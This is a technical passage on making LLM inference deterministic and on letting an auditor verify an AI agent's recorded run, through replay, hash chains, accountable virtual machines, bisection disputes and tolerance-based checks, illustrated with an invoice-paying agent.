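Ordinary libraries have many versions of the matrix multiplication routine and choose one according to the size of the matrices. The versions divide the work differently and use different processor instructions, some of which add numbers in a different order. To keep the order of addition the same, a library can use one version for every batch size and never split a sum between cores. Thinking Machines' implementation was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library, with the largest losses for small batches. Gond and colleagues later measured a peak speed 63% below the standard library's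 for one of the matrix shapes in Llama-3.1-8B.

To produce a token, the model uses attention to combine information from all the earlier tokens, weighted by relevance. The server caches intermediate results for those tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The order of addition can change during attention.

First, some routines process cached and new tokens separately. With blocks of 32 tokens, 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones need five blocks, three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If none of the 128 tokens were cached, the routine would need only four blocks and would group the numbers differently. Putting the new tokens in the cache first and then processing all 128 together solves this.

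Second, the routine often splits a long text between cores, and the number of pieces depends on how many cores are free. It might divide 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 one time and two pieces of 500 the next. The batch-invariant routine fixes the size of the pieces. With a size of 256, it always divides 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

Servers also split long prompts so that requests can share processing time, and where they split a prompt can depend on which other requests are waiting. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used open-source model server, moved these splits to multiples of the fixed piece size.

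### What batch invariance costs

Thinking Machines timed its method by having a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, generate 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each on one GPU. The standard version of vLLM, another open-source model server, took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and one with an improved attention routine took 42.

Hatta describes the result as a throughput cost of 61.5%, but the figure is extra running time:

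$$\frac{42}{26} - 1 = 61.5\% \qquad\qquad 1 - \frac{26}{42} = 38.1\%$$

Throughput, the amount of text generated per second, fell by 38.1%. With a 61.5% drop, the job would have taken about 68 seconds. Hatta also attributes the 1,000 identical outputs to Qwen3-8B, the model used in the timing test.

The 34.35% that Hatta quotes for SGLang is also extra running time. LMSYS timed 256 requests of three lengths with two attention routines. The six increases in running time ranged from 24.4% to 46.0%. Their average, 34.35%, is equivalent to a fall in throughput of about 26%. With a third routine, the increase was 45–55%. The requests were much longer than those Thinking Machines used, so comparing the two percentages doesn't show how much SGLang's developers improved the method.

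Later tests on larger models found higher overhead. Xin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes in vLLM 0.26.0 and a 2026 development version of SGLang. *BlockLock* (2026) also reports a test of vLLM's deterministic mode.

| Test | Server | Models and hardware | Deterministic mode relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | SGLang | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 1.24–1.55 times the total time |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang | Llama-3.1-8B, one GPU | 1.39–1.49 times the median time per request |
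| Xin and colleagues | SGLang | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four GPUs | 1.59–6.34 times the time per output token |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four GPUs | 2.83–10.3 times the time per output token |
| *BlockLock* | vLLM | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B | More than twice the total time |

The highest figures include time spent waiting in a queue. Xin and colleagues sent requests at rates based on what the normal server could handle, so on some workloads the slower deterministic server kept falling further behind. The computation itself slowed down less. In SGLang, generating one token for each request in a batch took 1.36 to 2 times as long as usual. A company could avoid the queues by paying for more servers.

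### When a deterministic mode still varies

Batch size is only one of the things that can change how a server computes a reply. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, propose a stricter definition of determinism. For each request, they list the scores and the token at every position of the output. Take two requests with the same prompt, the same sampler state and the same model and configuration, and call their lists $v_1$ and $v_2$. The system is deterministic if one list is always the beginning of the other:

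$$v_1 \preceq v_2 \;\;\lor\;\; v_2 \preceq v_1$$

The lists may differ in length because one request may not have finished. In Clarkson and Schneider's terms, this is a 2-safety hyperproperty, because two finite runs are enough to show a violation.

Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang by varying the batch, how the server split long prompts, and whether it used cached text. They also compared generating a reply one token at a time with processing the finished reply all at once.

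On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison. The fourth, SGLang with an attention routine written in Triton, matched in 3 of 384 comparisons between generating a reply and processing it afterwards. On Gemma3-4B, all four configurations had mismatches in every test. For example, vLLM with one attention routine matched in 193 of 296 comparisons between batches.

These tests compared the raw bits of the scores. Most small differences in scores wouldn't change the text, but they matter to an auditor who wants to check a finished reply by processing it all at once, which is faster than generating it again.

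Vosti, the model server that Qin and colleagues built, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It has a computer-checked proof that scheduling and caching don't change a request's scores. The proof takes about 65,000 lines of code, compared with 14,000 for the engine, and relies on the compiler and the GPU working correctly. In a simulated agent workload, Vosti finished sessions 1.14 to 2.2 times faster than vLLM's deterministic mode, but it was slower than SGLang's. It currently runs on only one GPU.

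Agents that run at a temperature above zero also need repeatable random draws. SGLang gives each request its own seed and uses it to generate noise, which it adds to the token scores before picking the highest-scoring token, so the same scores and seed always give the same token. But Xin and colleagues found that the result changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used a different sampling method. It stayed the same when every request used ordinary temperature sampling.

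### Keeping the fast routines

The deterministic modes are slow largely because they use a single conservative routine for each operation. An alternative is to keep the standard routines and control the conditions that change the order in which they add numbers.

Most of these routines treat every row in a batch the same way as long as the batch size doesn't change. The simplest solution is to process one request at a time, but this leaves much of the GPU idle. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads each batch to a fixed size with dummy rows. In tests on three large models, this gave 15–324% more throughput than batch-invariant routines. It works best when many requests run at once and all need deterministic output. *BlockLock* also fixes the shape of the batch. With groups of four requests, it added 5.4–6.9% to vLLM's normal running time.

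Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, lets the batch size vary but stops it from influencing the choice of routine. The program that makes this choice reads values such as the number of tokens in the batch. Detent analyses the program, finds the fewest values it must fix to block that influence, and tests which settings are fastest for the expected workload. With Detent, each output token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as on the normal server, averaged over the loads of each workload.

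Detent's outputs are repeatable only if these settings stay the same. An operator who retunes the system has to save the old settings, or an auditor won't be able to recompute earlier replies. Leaving the settings unchanged can slow the system down if the workload changes. In one test, processing long documents took 4.17 times as long with settings tuned for short chats as with settings tuned for those documents.

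### Generating first and checking afterwards

Gond and colleagues observed that most tokens are the same from run to run even on an ordinary server. Their system, LLM-42, therefore generates text at normal speed, then checks it with a fixed-size calculation and corrects any differences.

Suppose the model has begun its answer at step 7 with "Both", and the fast routines add "checks", "passed" and "so". LLM-42 processes these four words in a single pass and computes which word should follow each one:

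1. After "Both", the check gives "checks", which matches.
2. After "Both checks", it gives "passed", which also matches.
3. After "Both checks passed", it gives "and" instead of "so". LLM-42 discards "so", keeps "and", and continues from there.

If all the words match, LLM-42 keeps them and adds the next word from the check. Each check therefore adds at least one new word, so the process can't get stuck. LLM-42 also replaces the cached results for the accepted words with those from the check, because small differences in the cache could change later words. The user sees only words that have passed the check.

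The check is repeatable because it always processes the same number of tokens, adding dummy tokens at the end of a reply if there are too few. Checking more tokens at once is more efficient but wastes more work after a mismatch. LLM-42 recomputed about 7% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time and about 46% when it checked 256. Gond and colleagues solved this tradeoff by checking short stretches from several requests together.

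The main advantage of LLM-42 is that it adds overhead only to requests that need determinism. In one test, the normal server generated 931 tokens per second across 11 simultaneous requests. When one of those requests needed deterministic output, the rate fell to 415 with SGLang, which had to run the whole batch in its slower mode, but only to 911 with LLM-42.

LLM-42 did less well in a later comparison by Xin and colleagues on a newer version of SGLang. When every request needed determinism, its median response time was 3.9 to 5.1 times Detent's. When only 2% did, it was still 16–20% longer, although Detent made every request deterministic. LLM-42 had slightly higher throughput than Detent in one case, a batch of long documents with few deterministic requests. Xin and colleagues used their own port of LLM-42, but its response times were within 1.1% of the official version's.

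### Using a different number of GPUs

Large models often run on several GPUs, each of which computes part of every sum. With two GPUs, the order of addition doesn't affect the result because $a + b$ and $b + a$ round to the same value. With more than two, the result can depend on how the partial sums are grouped. SGLang's deterministic mode worked on only one or two GPUs when LMSYS introduced it. Detent works on up to eight, but the auditor has to use the same number as the operator.

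Xin and colleagues describe a method called TBIK that removes this restriction by using one fixed tree of additions, much like the one Aviram and Ford proposed for ordinary parallel programs. Two GPUs can each compute half of the tree, or four can each compute a quarter, and the grouping of the additions, and therefore the rounding, stays the same. An auditor could then recompute a reply on fewer GPUs than the operator used, provided they were the same type and had enough memory for the model.

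### Using a different type of GPU

An auditor may not have the same type of GPU as the operator. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on Nvidia's A100, L40S and H100 at temperature zero. Depending on the model and the test, 31–100% of problems produced different text on at least two of the GPUs. Libraries choose different routines for each type of GPU, and the tensor cores, special circuits for fast matrix multiplication, round differently from one generation to the next.

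Cooper and colleagues also found that outputs can differ because the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When they ran tests over two days, the change of date alone caused up to 37.6% of the outputs to differ between GPUs.

Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast makes the arithmetic more precise by storing the weights in BF16 but converting them to FP32 for each calculation. Running the whole model in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16, and LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, LayerCast reduced the share of problems on which the text differed to 0.51% or less.

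LayerCast makes a flipped token unlikely but not impossible, because the scores still differed slightly between GPUs. Near a tie, the share of tokens at risk is roughly proportional to the rounding error, so making the error ten times smaller makes flips about ten times rarer, but only exact agreement eliminates them.

Cooper and colleagues' ReproFuse makes the matrix multiplications in a model's linear layers produce identical results on all three GPUs. It avoids the tensor cores and uses ordinary FP32 instructions, whose results follow a published standard. It divides each sum based only on the shapes of the matrices and always adds the pieces in the same order.

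ReproFuse also turns off automatic tuning, which tests several versions of a routine and keeps the fastest. Cooper and colleagues found that tuning selected the same version on all three GPUs for only three of nine matrix shapes. Even on a single GPU, repeating the tuning changed the version selected for one shape.

The guarantee covers only the linear layers. Attention, normalisation and sampling can still vary, and in one of the 12 combinations of model and test, one problem gave a different result. The attention routine caused the difference, which occurred where the model had reached an exact tie on the H100.

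ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast, but LayerCast is slow. ReproFuse's typical matrix multiplication took 2.4 times as long as less precise arithmetic on the tensor cores when generating text, and 5.6 times as long when processing a prompt. Avoiding the tensor cores also leaves the main strength of an expensive GPU unused. In one test, the H100 was slower than the cheaper L40S on four of five layers.

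Integers add exactly as long as the total fits in the available space, so adding them in any order, on any number or type of GPU, gives the same bits. But as Thinking Machines notes, models use floating point because they need very large and very small numbers at once. To use integers instead, a developer has to multiply the model's numbers by scale factors and round them, which loses some detail, and find exact substitutes for operations such as square roots.

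The scale factors can also bring back the original problem. Xin and colleagues warn that some systems that use 8-bit numbers compute a single scale factor for the whole batch, so one user's request can change the rounding of another's. Using a fixed scale factor, or a separate one for each token, avoids this.

### What users of hosted models cannot reproduce

All these methods require control of the server. A company that calls a model over the internet can save its prompts and settings, but it usually can't recreate the calculation that produced the reply.

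Hatta notes that a vendor can withdraw a hosted service. If that happens and the model's weights were never public, no outsider can recompute the old replies, even with a complete log. A company that uses an open-weight model can keep its own copy.

Saving a model's name and seed isn't enough to reproduce its output, which also depends on many settings that users can't see. These include the number format, the server software version, the attention routine, the way the server breaks up long prompts, and any text the provider adds to the prompt. The proof for Vosti doesn't extend to a different number format, compiler version or type of hardware, and Detent's outputs match only within one deployment with one group of settings.

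Users normally don't know which type of GPU handled a request, or how many GPUs were used. The provider might run the same model on A100s in one data centre and H100s in another. Two identical requests could then get different replies even if each data centre were fully deterministic.

A provider could solve part of this by offering determinism as an option. LLM-42 can already turn it on for a single request, so other customers would keep most of their speed. The provider would also have to keep old models and configurations available and use the same type of hardware for the recomputation. Even then, the auditor would depend on the provider to run the check honestly.

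A company that needs an auditor to recompute the model's output independently has to use a model whose weights it can share with the auditor. It should save the exact weights, software versions, server settings, and type and number of GPUs with each run. If the invoice agent uses a closed hosted model, the auditor has to rely on the provider's records to confirm that the model produced the word "Pay" at step 7, or accept a near match as evidence.

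## How a second party checks a replay

To check the €4,180 payment by replay, an auditor needs the exact code that ran, its starting state and every recorded input. The auditor also needs evidence that the operator locked the record before the audit. Otherwise, the operator could forge a log whose inputs and actions match, and it would pass the replay.

### Fixing the record before the audit

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable by including each entry's hash in the calculation of the next. Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues (2010), in *Accountable Virtual Machines*, compute the hash of entry $i$ as

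$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, s_i \,\|\, t_i \,\|\, H(c_i)), \qquad h_0 = 0$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $s_i$ is the entry's number, $t_i$ its type and $c_i$ its content, and $\|$ means joining data end to end.

Suppose the invoice run has nine entries and the operator sends $h_9$ to the auditor on the day of the payment. If the operator later changes the account number in entry 5, $h_5$ changes, and so does every hash after it. The operator can recompute the chain, but the new $h_9$ won't match the one the auditor holds, because finding different content with the same hash is computationally infeasible. The first entry can contain hashes of the code and the starting state, so the operator can't replace those without detection either.

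Until an outsider receives a hash from the chain, the operator can rewrite any entry in the log undetected. A hash chain also can't show whether an input was true when the operator logged it, or reveal events that never entered the log, such as a payment made through another program. An operator could also keep two chains and show each to a different auditor. The auditors would discover this only by comparing the hashes they received.

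### Accountable virtual machines

Haeberlen and colleagues combined a hash chain with replay of a whole virtual machine. In their basic scenario, Bob runs software that Alice relies on, but Alice can only exchange messages with his computer. She has a trusted copy of the virtual machine, the reference machine. Bob's machine counts as correct if the reference machine can produce the same network output from the same starting state and network inputs.

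A program underneath Bob's virtual machine, the monitor, logs its messages and other nondeterministic inputs. It also attaches an authenticator to each outgoing message:

$$a_i = (s_i,\; h_i,\; \sigma(s_i \,\|\, h_i))$$

The last part of the authenticator is a digital signature, which only the holder of Bob's private key can produce but anyone can check. Bob's machine also sends the previous hash, so Alice can confirm that $h_i$ covers the message she received. Each authenticator commits Bob to the entire log up to that message. Alice signs her own messages so that Bob can't forge them. Both sides acknowledge the messages they receive, which exposes dropped messages.

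If the invoice agent ran this way, its payment order to the bank would include an authenticator. The bank would then hold a commitment to everything the agent had logged before paying, including the register's reply. The bank would have to cooperate, but the operator could also regularly send authenticators to the auditor.

An audit has three steps:

1. Alice requests the log and checks it against the authenticators she has collected. If Bob refuses to provide it, his signature proves to others that the entries should exist.
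2. Her software checks the signatures and acknowledgements, and whether the logged messages match the data that entered and left the virtual machine.
3. She replays the log on the reference machine. If the outputs differ, or the program requests its inputs in a different order, the audit reports a fault.

Anyone else with the log, the authenticators and the reference machine can repeat these steps without trusting Alice or Bob.

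Alice doesn't have to trust the monitor either, although Bob controls it. If Bob changes the log after sending an authenticator, the hashes no longer match. If he instead runs modified software that sends a message the real software could never send, no set of logged inputs will make the reference machine produce that message.

Haeberlen and colleagues show that a full audit always detects a faulty machine and never flags a correct one, if the signatures and hashes are secure. "Faulty" here means different from the reference machine, so if the reference software contains the invoice agent's incorrect account check, the wrong payment passes the audit.

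The audit also can't verify inputs that don't come from the network. Bob could invent a keystroke, and the invoice agent's operator could choose a false date or a convenient random number. Network inputs are safer only if their senders sign them. To protect the agent's most important inputs, the supplier register would have to sign its replies, and a hosted model's provider would have to sign the model's text.

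### Catching cheats in an online game

Haeberlen and colleagues tested the method on Counterstrike, a multiplayer shooting game whose players have a strong incentive to modify the software. They downloaded 26 cheats from internet forums and found that a player would have to install each one inside the virtual machine, so replay on a clean copy would expose all 26.

For 22 of the cheats, this result depends on how they are currently built. For example, a determined cheater could run an aimbot, which aims the player's weapon automatically, outside the virtual machine and feed in false mouse movements that look like ordinary local inputs. The other four cheats are detectable however they are built, because they produce impossible behavior. If a player has 30 bullets and fires 31, no correct run of the game can match the messages.

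The researchers ran four of the cheats in actual games. The cheating players failed their audits and the honest players passed. The result for the remaining cheats comes from examining how they work.

| Measure | Ordinary game | Accountable virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Frames per second | 158 | 137 |
| Network round trip | 0.19 ms | About 5 ms |
| Data sent by the machine hosting the game | 22 kilobits per second | 215.5 kilobits per second |
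| Compressed log | None | 148 MB per hour |

Recording for replay alone reduced the frame rate by about 11%, which accounts for most of the 13% fall. Traffic increased greatly because the game sends many tiny packets and the monitor signs each one. An agent that sends a few long messages would have proportionally less traffic overhead.

The signatures used 768-bit keys, which only had to stay secure for a few days or weeks after a game. A company that keeps logs for months would need stronger keys. The prototype also supported only one virtual processor core.

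With its normal frame-rate limit on, the game waited between frames by reading the clock repeatedly, and the monitor had to log every reading. This unexpectedly made the log grow 18 times faster. Slightly delaying repeated readings solved the problem and reduced the frame rate by only 3%.

A full audit of a 2,216-second log took 2,031 seconds, almost all of it spent on the replay. Because the replay skips periods when the processor was idle, auditing an agent that mostly waits for replies could take much less time than the original run. Players could also audit each other during the game, but the frame rate fell from 137 to 104 frames per second when each player audited two others.

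### Replaying a random sample

When a full audit would take too long, the auditor can replay only some segments of the log. Each segment starts from a snapshot of the machine's state, and the hash chain includes a hash of that snapshot. If $m$ of $N$ segments are false and the auditor replays $k$ chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-m}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

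The fraction is the probability that all $k$ chosen segments come from the $N-m$ that are not false. If 10 of 1,000 segments are false and the auditor replays 100, the chance of catching at least one is about 65%. If only one is false, the chance is 10%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need to replay 258 segments in the first case and 950 in the second.

Random checks work well for finding a fault that recurs, such as a modified harness that skips the account check every day, but they can easily miss a single fraudulent payment. The auditor can improve the odds of finding one by always replaying the segments with the largest payments. The auditor should choose the other segments only after the operator has committed to the log, because an operator who knew the selection in advance could put the fraud in a segment that won't be replayed.

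One false segment can also affect all the later ones. Suppose the operator secretly changes a stored account number in segment 412. Segment 413 starts from a snapshot that already contains the wrong number, so it and all later segments replay correctly. Only a replay of segment 412 would reveal the change. Haeberlen and colleagues therefore suggest also checking segments where a fault could have lasting effects, such as those that set up the system or generate keys.

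Snapshots add overhead. In a 75-minute database test with a snapshot every five minutes, each snapshot took about five seconds to record and included roughly 530 MB of memory. Checking a series of segments took longer as the series grew, and every series also required a fixed amount of time to transfer and load the first snapshot.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Sometimes two parties replay the same run and get different results, and the person who has to judge between them lacks the computing power to replay all of it. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) describes a solution that Canetti and colleagues developed for ordinary programs. If both parties started from the same state but ended in different ones, their replays must have a first step at which they diverged.

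Two parties who disagree about the result of a run can use bisection to find the first step where their executions differ. Suppose the run has 1,000,000 steps. Each party gives a referee a hash of the program's state after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the first divergence is in the second half. If they differ, it is in the first half. The parties repeat this on the half that contains the divergence, and after at most 20 rounds they have a single step whose starting state they agree on and whose result they dispute. The referee executes only that step and rejects any party whose result is wrong.

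The referee accepts the correct result as long as at least one party is honest. It may accept a false result if all the parties are dishonest, and there is no dispute for it to settle if they all report the same false result.

#### Why the steps must match exactly

*AGNT2* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes using bisection on a blockchain where software agents hire and pay one another. It requires every step to produce bit-identical results from bit-identical inputs, however the system schedules parallel work. Like DTVM's contracts, the steps therefore cannot read the clock or use local random numbers.

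The parties' results must match exactly because a one-bit difference produces a completely different hash. If two honest parties' processors rounded a number differently, bisection would find that harmless difference, and the referee would reject whichever result didn't match its own.

Ruan and Zhang keep model calls outside the disputed computation because a second call can produce different text. The blockchain treats the model's response as an input and stores its hash. A dispute can show that the system released a payment before the agent responded, but not that the response was wrong or that a particular model wrote it.

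Someone also has to raise the dispute within the one hour the design allows. Ruan and Zhang estimate that an honest observer would need 8 to 12 minutes in the worst case to fetch the data, recompute the result and submit a challenge. They haven't implemented the bisection protocol or the program that would check the final step.

#### Including the model

Arun and colleagues make the model's arithmetic reproducible so that a replay can include the model. Their library, RepOps, performs floating-point operations in the same order on different types of hardware. It added about 60% overhead when running or training a one-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100 GPU.

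In a dispute about training, the referee finds the first training step where the parties' results differ, then the first operation in that step where they differ, such as a matrix multiplication. Running that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The parties can save 20 checkpoints of the model instead of one after every step. If they add more closely spaced checkpoints only where they disagree, they repeat less than 6% of the training to settle a dispute.

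At least two parties must run the original computation, which at least doubles the total work, even before the overhead of RepOps. This is still far less work than producing a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, which Arun and colleagues put at 10,000 or more times the work of running the program.

### Accepting a near match

Exact matching fails if the auditor can't reproduce the operator's arithmetic. The auditor can instead allow small differences and look for deviations too large for rounding to explain.

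*TAO* (2025) checks a replay through a dispute game, which narrows the disagreement to a single operation whose inputs both sides accept. Either a committee vote or a theoretical limit on rounding error then settles the dispute. The limit is always valid, but it becomes too loose to be useful over a whole deep network, so *TAO* applies it only to single operations. When there was no dispute, the method added about 0.3% to the response time of Qwen3-8B.

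Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, compare the model's tokens instead. The provider and the auditor use the same seed to generate the random noise that sampling adds to the token scores. The auditor feeds the prompt and the finished reply through a trusted copy of the model, which is often three to five times faster than generating the reply again. For each position, the auditor calculates how far the provider's token $t^*$ fell short of the token $\hat t$ that the trusted copy would have chosen:

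$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's score for a token, $T$ is the temperature and $g$ is the shared noise. If the tokens match, $\delta$ is zero. Over 98% of tokens matched between honest providers and the auditor.

Suppose that at step 7 the auditor's copy gives "Hold" a total of 12.00 and "Pay" 11.99, but the log contains "Pay". Rounding could explain the mismatch because the totals differ by only 0.01, but the operator could also have preferred "Pay" and edited the log. If "Pay" had a total of 7, rounding would be a very unlikely explanation. Tolerating rounding differences therefore gives a dishonest operator some freedom to alter the log wherever two tokens nearly tie.

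#### How often it detects a change

One token usually provides too little evidence, so Karvonen and colleagues averaged the differences over many tokens. They measured detection with AUC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, and counted only false-alarm rates up to 1%. Within 300 tokens, the method detected a model whose weights had been compressed to four bits, with an AUC above 0.999. Detecting cached results compressed to eight bits typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

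The method became less sensitive when the honest examples came from different types of GPU. With those examples, the standard test for Qwen3-30B-A3B couldn't reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, or a bug that chose randomly between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. It detected both within a few thousand tokens when the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider. Giving more weight to rare, large deviations also restored much of the sensitivity.

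Someone still has to decide which differences are acceptable. One honest implementation of that model differed from the reference about as much as a version with compressed cached results did. Karvonen and colleagues left the honest implementation out of the main comparison because including it would have made real changes harder to detect.

These results help an auditor who wants to know whether a provider generally runs the model it advertises, but they give much weaker support to a claim about one short reply, such as "Pay". The auditor also needs the model's weights and, at temperatures above zero, the seed and the sampling method. An auditor who checks only replies at temperature zero doesn't need a seed, but a dishonest provider could run the correct model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

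Comparing the model's internal values is more sensitive. Karvonen and colleagues used compressed fingerprints of these values to detect four-bit weights from two tokens. But the fingerprints don't show that the model chose the words, because a provider could produce valid fingerprints by running text it wrote itself through the correct model.

### Faults smaller than the tolerance

Chen (2026) argues in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* that agreement within a tolerance can't establish that two routines are equivalent. Chen studied models that multiply 8-bit integers. The integer sums are exact in any order, so two correct routines can differ only afterwards, when they multiply the sums by scale factors and round the results to BF16.

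Chen added faults to this last stage, such as rounding twice or using less precise scale factors, and tested them on 196 layers of Qwen3-1.7B. The checks allowed results to differ by one spacing, the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers. This is the smallest tolerance that accepts any difference between correct routines. Four of the five faults went undetected in all 4,704 test cases. In many of those cases the fault changed no output. In more than 1,000 it did, but never by more than one spacing, so no tolerance could separate these faults from legitimate rounding.

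Small differences can still change the text. With the models' ordinary scale factors, two standard routines produced different text for all eight test prompts at each of three model sizes.

Chen solves this by using only powers of two as scale factors. Multiplying a floating-point number by a power of two normally changes only its exponent, so it causes no rounding and the order of the multiplications doesn't matter. With this change, the two routines produced identical text for all eight prompts at every size. The auditor can therefore require exact equality. This stricter check caught the fifth fault, incorrect rounding of the final result, whenever the fault changed an output.

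The loss of accuracy was small. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, changed by +0.32% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, −0.28% for the one with 8 billion and +0.48% for the one with 14 billion. Chen tested one family of models and one pair of routines on a single type of GPU, so the accuracy figures may not apply elsewhere. The argument against tolerance is more general, since one undetected fault shows that passing the check doesn't prove equivalence.

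Karvonen and colleagues' method can detect small errors if they add up to a consistent pattern over thousands of tokens, but it can't certify that every calculation was correct.

### The replay theorem and its assumptions

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) formally states what a valid record of an agent's run guarantees. The record consists of a contract $C$, which lists what the agent may do; a trace $T$, which contains the run's signed and hash-linked events; and a replay context $R$, which contains the software versions, seeds and captured inputs.

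A program called the validator checks that the record is well formed, that the run and each of its actions had permission, and that refused actions had no effect. It also checks the signatures and hashes, and whether the replay context matches what the events declare. If everything passes, $\mathrm{PoE}(C,T,R)=1$. The replay theorem then says:

$$\mathrm{PoE}(C,T,R)=1 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Replay}(C,T,R) = \text{the original result and lasting changes}$$

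This also assumes that the program executing the steps is deterministic and that every step declares everything it reads. The proof goes through the events in order and shows that each step leaves the replay in the same state as the original run.

The most important assumption is that every input is declared, because the validator can't check it. If the invoice harness reads the date without declaring it, every signature, hash and permission is still valid, so the record passes even though a later replay may diverge. Rhodes and Kang construct a similar example and acknowledge that a validator can't detect a hidden input from the trace alone. A recorder underneath the program, as in ReVirt or an accountable virtual machine, makes the assumption much safer because it doesn't rely on the developer to declare each input.

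Rhodes and Kang also limit the probability that an attacker gets the validator to accept a run that violates one of their guarantees:

$$\Pr[\text{attack succeeds}] \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda) + \epsilon_{\text{tc}} + \epsilon_{\text{dep}} + \epsilon_{\text{clock}}$$

The first term is the negligible chance of breaking the signatures or hashes. The others are the probabilities that an action is missing from the trace, that an input is undeclared and that the recorder's clock runs backwards. Rhodes and Kang don't estimate these three, so the formula shows where the system could fail but not how likely it is to fail. The formula also applies only if nobody has compromised the keys used to sign permissions and log entries. An operator who controls those keys could sign a false history, so an outside party still needs to hold earlier hashes.

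In a prototype, the checks added about 2.7 milliseconds to a run. The validator rejected every record from attacks that bypassed the permission system or altered the trace, in 10,000 trials of each type. Rhodes and Kang say that these results confirm that the mechanism works but don't establish its security, because the attacks broke rules that the validator explicitly checks.

One proposal for preventing unrecorded actions is to give only one component the credentials to make lasting changes, and to require it to get a signed receipt from the recorder before each change. For the invoice agent, this component would hold the bank credentials and log every payment before sending it. Anyone else who obtained those credentials could still make a payment that never appeared in the log.

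## What determinism costs in speed, expressiveness and privacy

Suppose a coding agent takes one hour to fix a bug when nobody records it. It spends 70% of the hour waiting for its language model, 20% running tool programs such as a compiler, and 10% waiting for the network. Making these parts repeatable slows each of them by a different factor. If part $i$ takes a share $f_i$ of the original run, its time grows by a factor $m_i$, and the parts don't overlap, the whole run takes

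$$\sum_i f_i\, m_i$$

times as long. For the model, take 1.34, the average that LMSYS measured for SGLang's deterministic mode. For the tools, take 1.5, about what O'Callahan and colleagues measured when rr recorded a file copy. The network takes as long as before:

$$0.70 \times 1.34 + 0.20 \times 1.5 + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 1.34$$

The hour becomes about 80 minutes. If the tool is instead a parallel build, which took 7.85 times as long under rr, the total is about 2.6 hours. The build took a fifth of the original hour but accounts for 85% of the added time.

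The operator can also choose which parts to make repeatable and which to treat as recorded inputs:

| What the operator does | Light tools | Parallel build |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model in deterministic mode and the tools under rr | 1.34× | 2.61× |
| Records the model's text and runs the tools under rr | 1.10× | 2.37× |
| Runs the model in deterministic mode and records only the tools' results | 1.24× | 1.24× |
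| Records only the model's text and the tools' results | About 1× | About 1× |

The method in the last row adds so little overhead because the recorder only copies data that already passes through the harness. Chawla and Koul measured 23 microseconds of overhead per recorded call for Chronicle. When they timed a real local model, calls averaged 3.14 seconds with recording on and 3.05 seconds with it off, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The tradeoff is that the auditor cannot recompute the model's text or step through the compiler.

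These factors are only illustrative. The run with light tools would take nearly five times as long with the highest figure from the later tests of SGLang on larger models (6.34), and 1.13 times as long with Detent's lowest (1.04).

Replay takes a different amount of time because the model's text and the network replies come from the record and only the tool programs run again. At rr's replay speeds for the lighter workloads, the auditor would need 9 to 19 minutes to replay the original hour, while the parallel build would take almost two and a half hours.

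### What programmers have to give up

A deterministic system can forbid a source of variation or let it in as a recorded input. Most of what programmers appear to lose falls into the second group:

| What the program needs | What the system has to prevent | What it can allow |
|---|---|---|
| The time | Reading a clock behind the recorder's back | A time that the runtime supplies and logs |
| Random numbers | Drawing them from an unrecorded source | Logged numbers, or a generator in a logged state |
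| Shared memory | Unrecorded races between threads | Turns in a fixed or logged order, or private copies that the program merges |
| A time limit | Stopping at a point that depends on an unlogged timer | A fuel limit, or a logged timeout and stopping point |
| A tool | A call that bypasses the recorder | A call whose result the recorder saves |
| A GPU | Direct access, under rr | A model on another machine, whose text arrives over the network |

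Systems differ in how much of this work they leave to the programmer. rr lets ordinary programs read the clock and intercepts the reading. It still has to disable some processor features, including hardware transactions, which let a thread make several changes to memory as a unit and undo them all if something interferes. Whether a transaction succeeds can depend on the state of the processor's cache, so rr patches the system's threading library to stop it from using transactions. Supporting ordinary programs also took a lot of development work. O'Callahan and colleagues estimated that rr had taken about five person-years by 2017.

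Tools that record at the level of model and tool calls are easier to build but support fewer programming patterns. Many agents read a model's reply while it is still arriving, for example to start a lookup early. Chronicle saves only the assembled reply, so it can't reproduce that behavior. It also doesn't yet raise recorded errors again during replay, so a developer can't use a recording to test how the harness handles an error such as a failed payment.

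Recording inputs makes a replay accurate, but it can slow an agent enough to miss a real-time deadline. For example, an agent that normally takes 40 milliseconds to cancel an order after a price change would take 60 if recording slowed it by a factor of 1.5. If the order had to be cancelled within 50 milliseconds, the agent would be too late.

### What a deterministic program can compute

None of these restrictions reduces the set of problems a program can solve in principle. The Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is deterministic, and adding random numbers doesn't extend the set. If a program uses at most $b$ random bits, a deterministic program can run it on all $2^b$ possible strings of bits and calculate the exact probability of each answer, though this could take impossibly long. The only ability a deterministic program loses is to produce output that is unpredictable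 to someone who knows its code and all its inputs.

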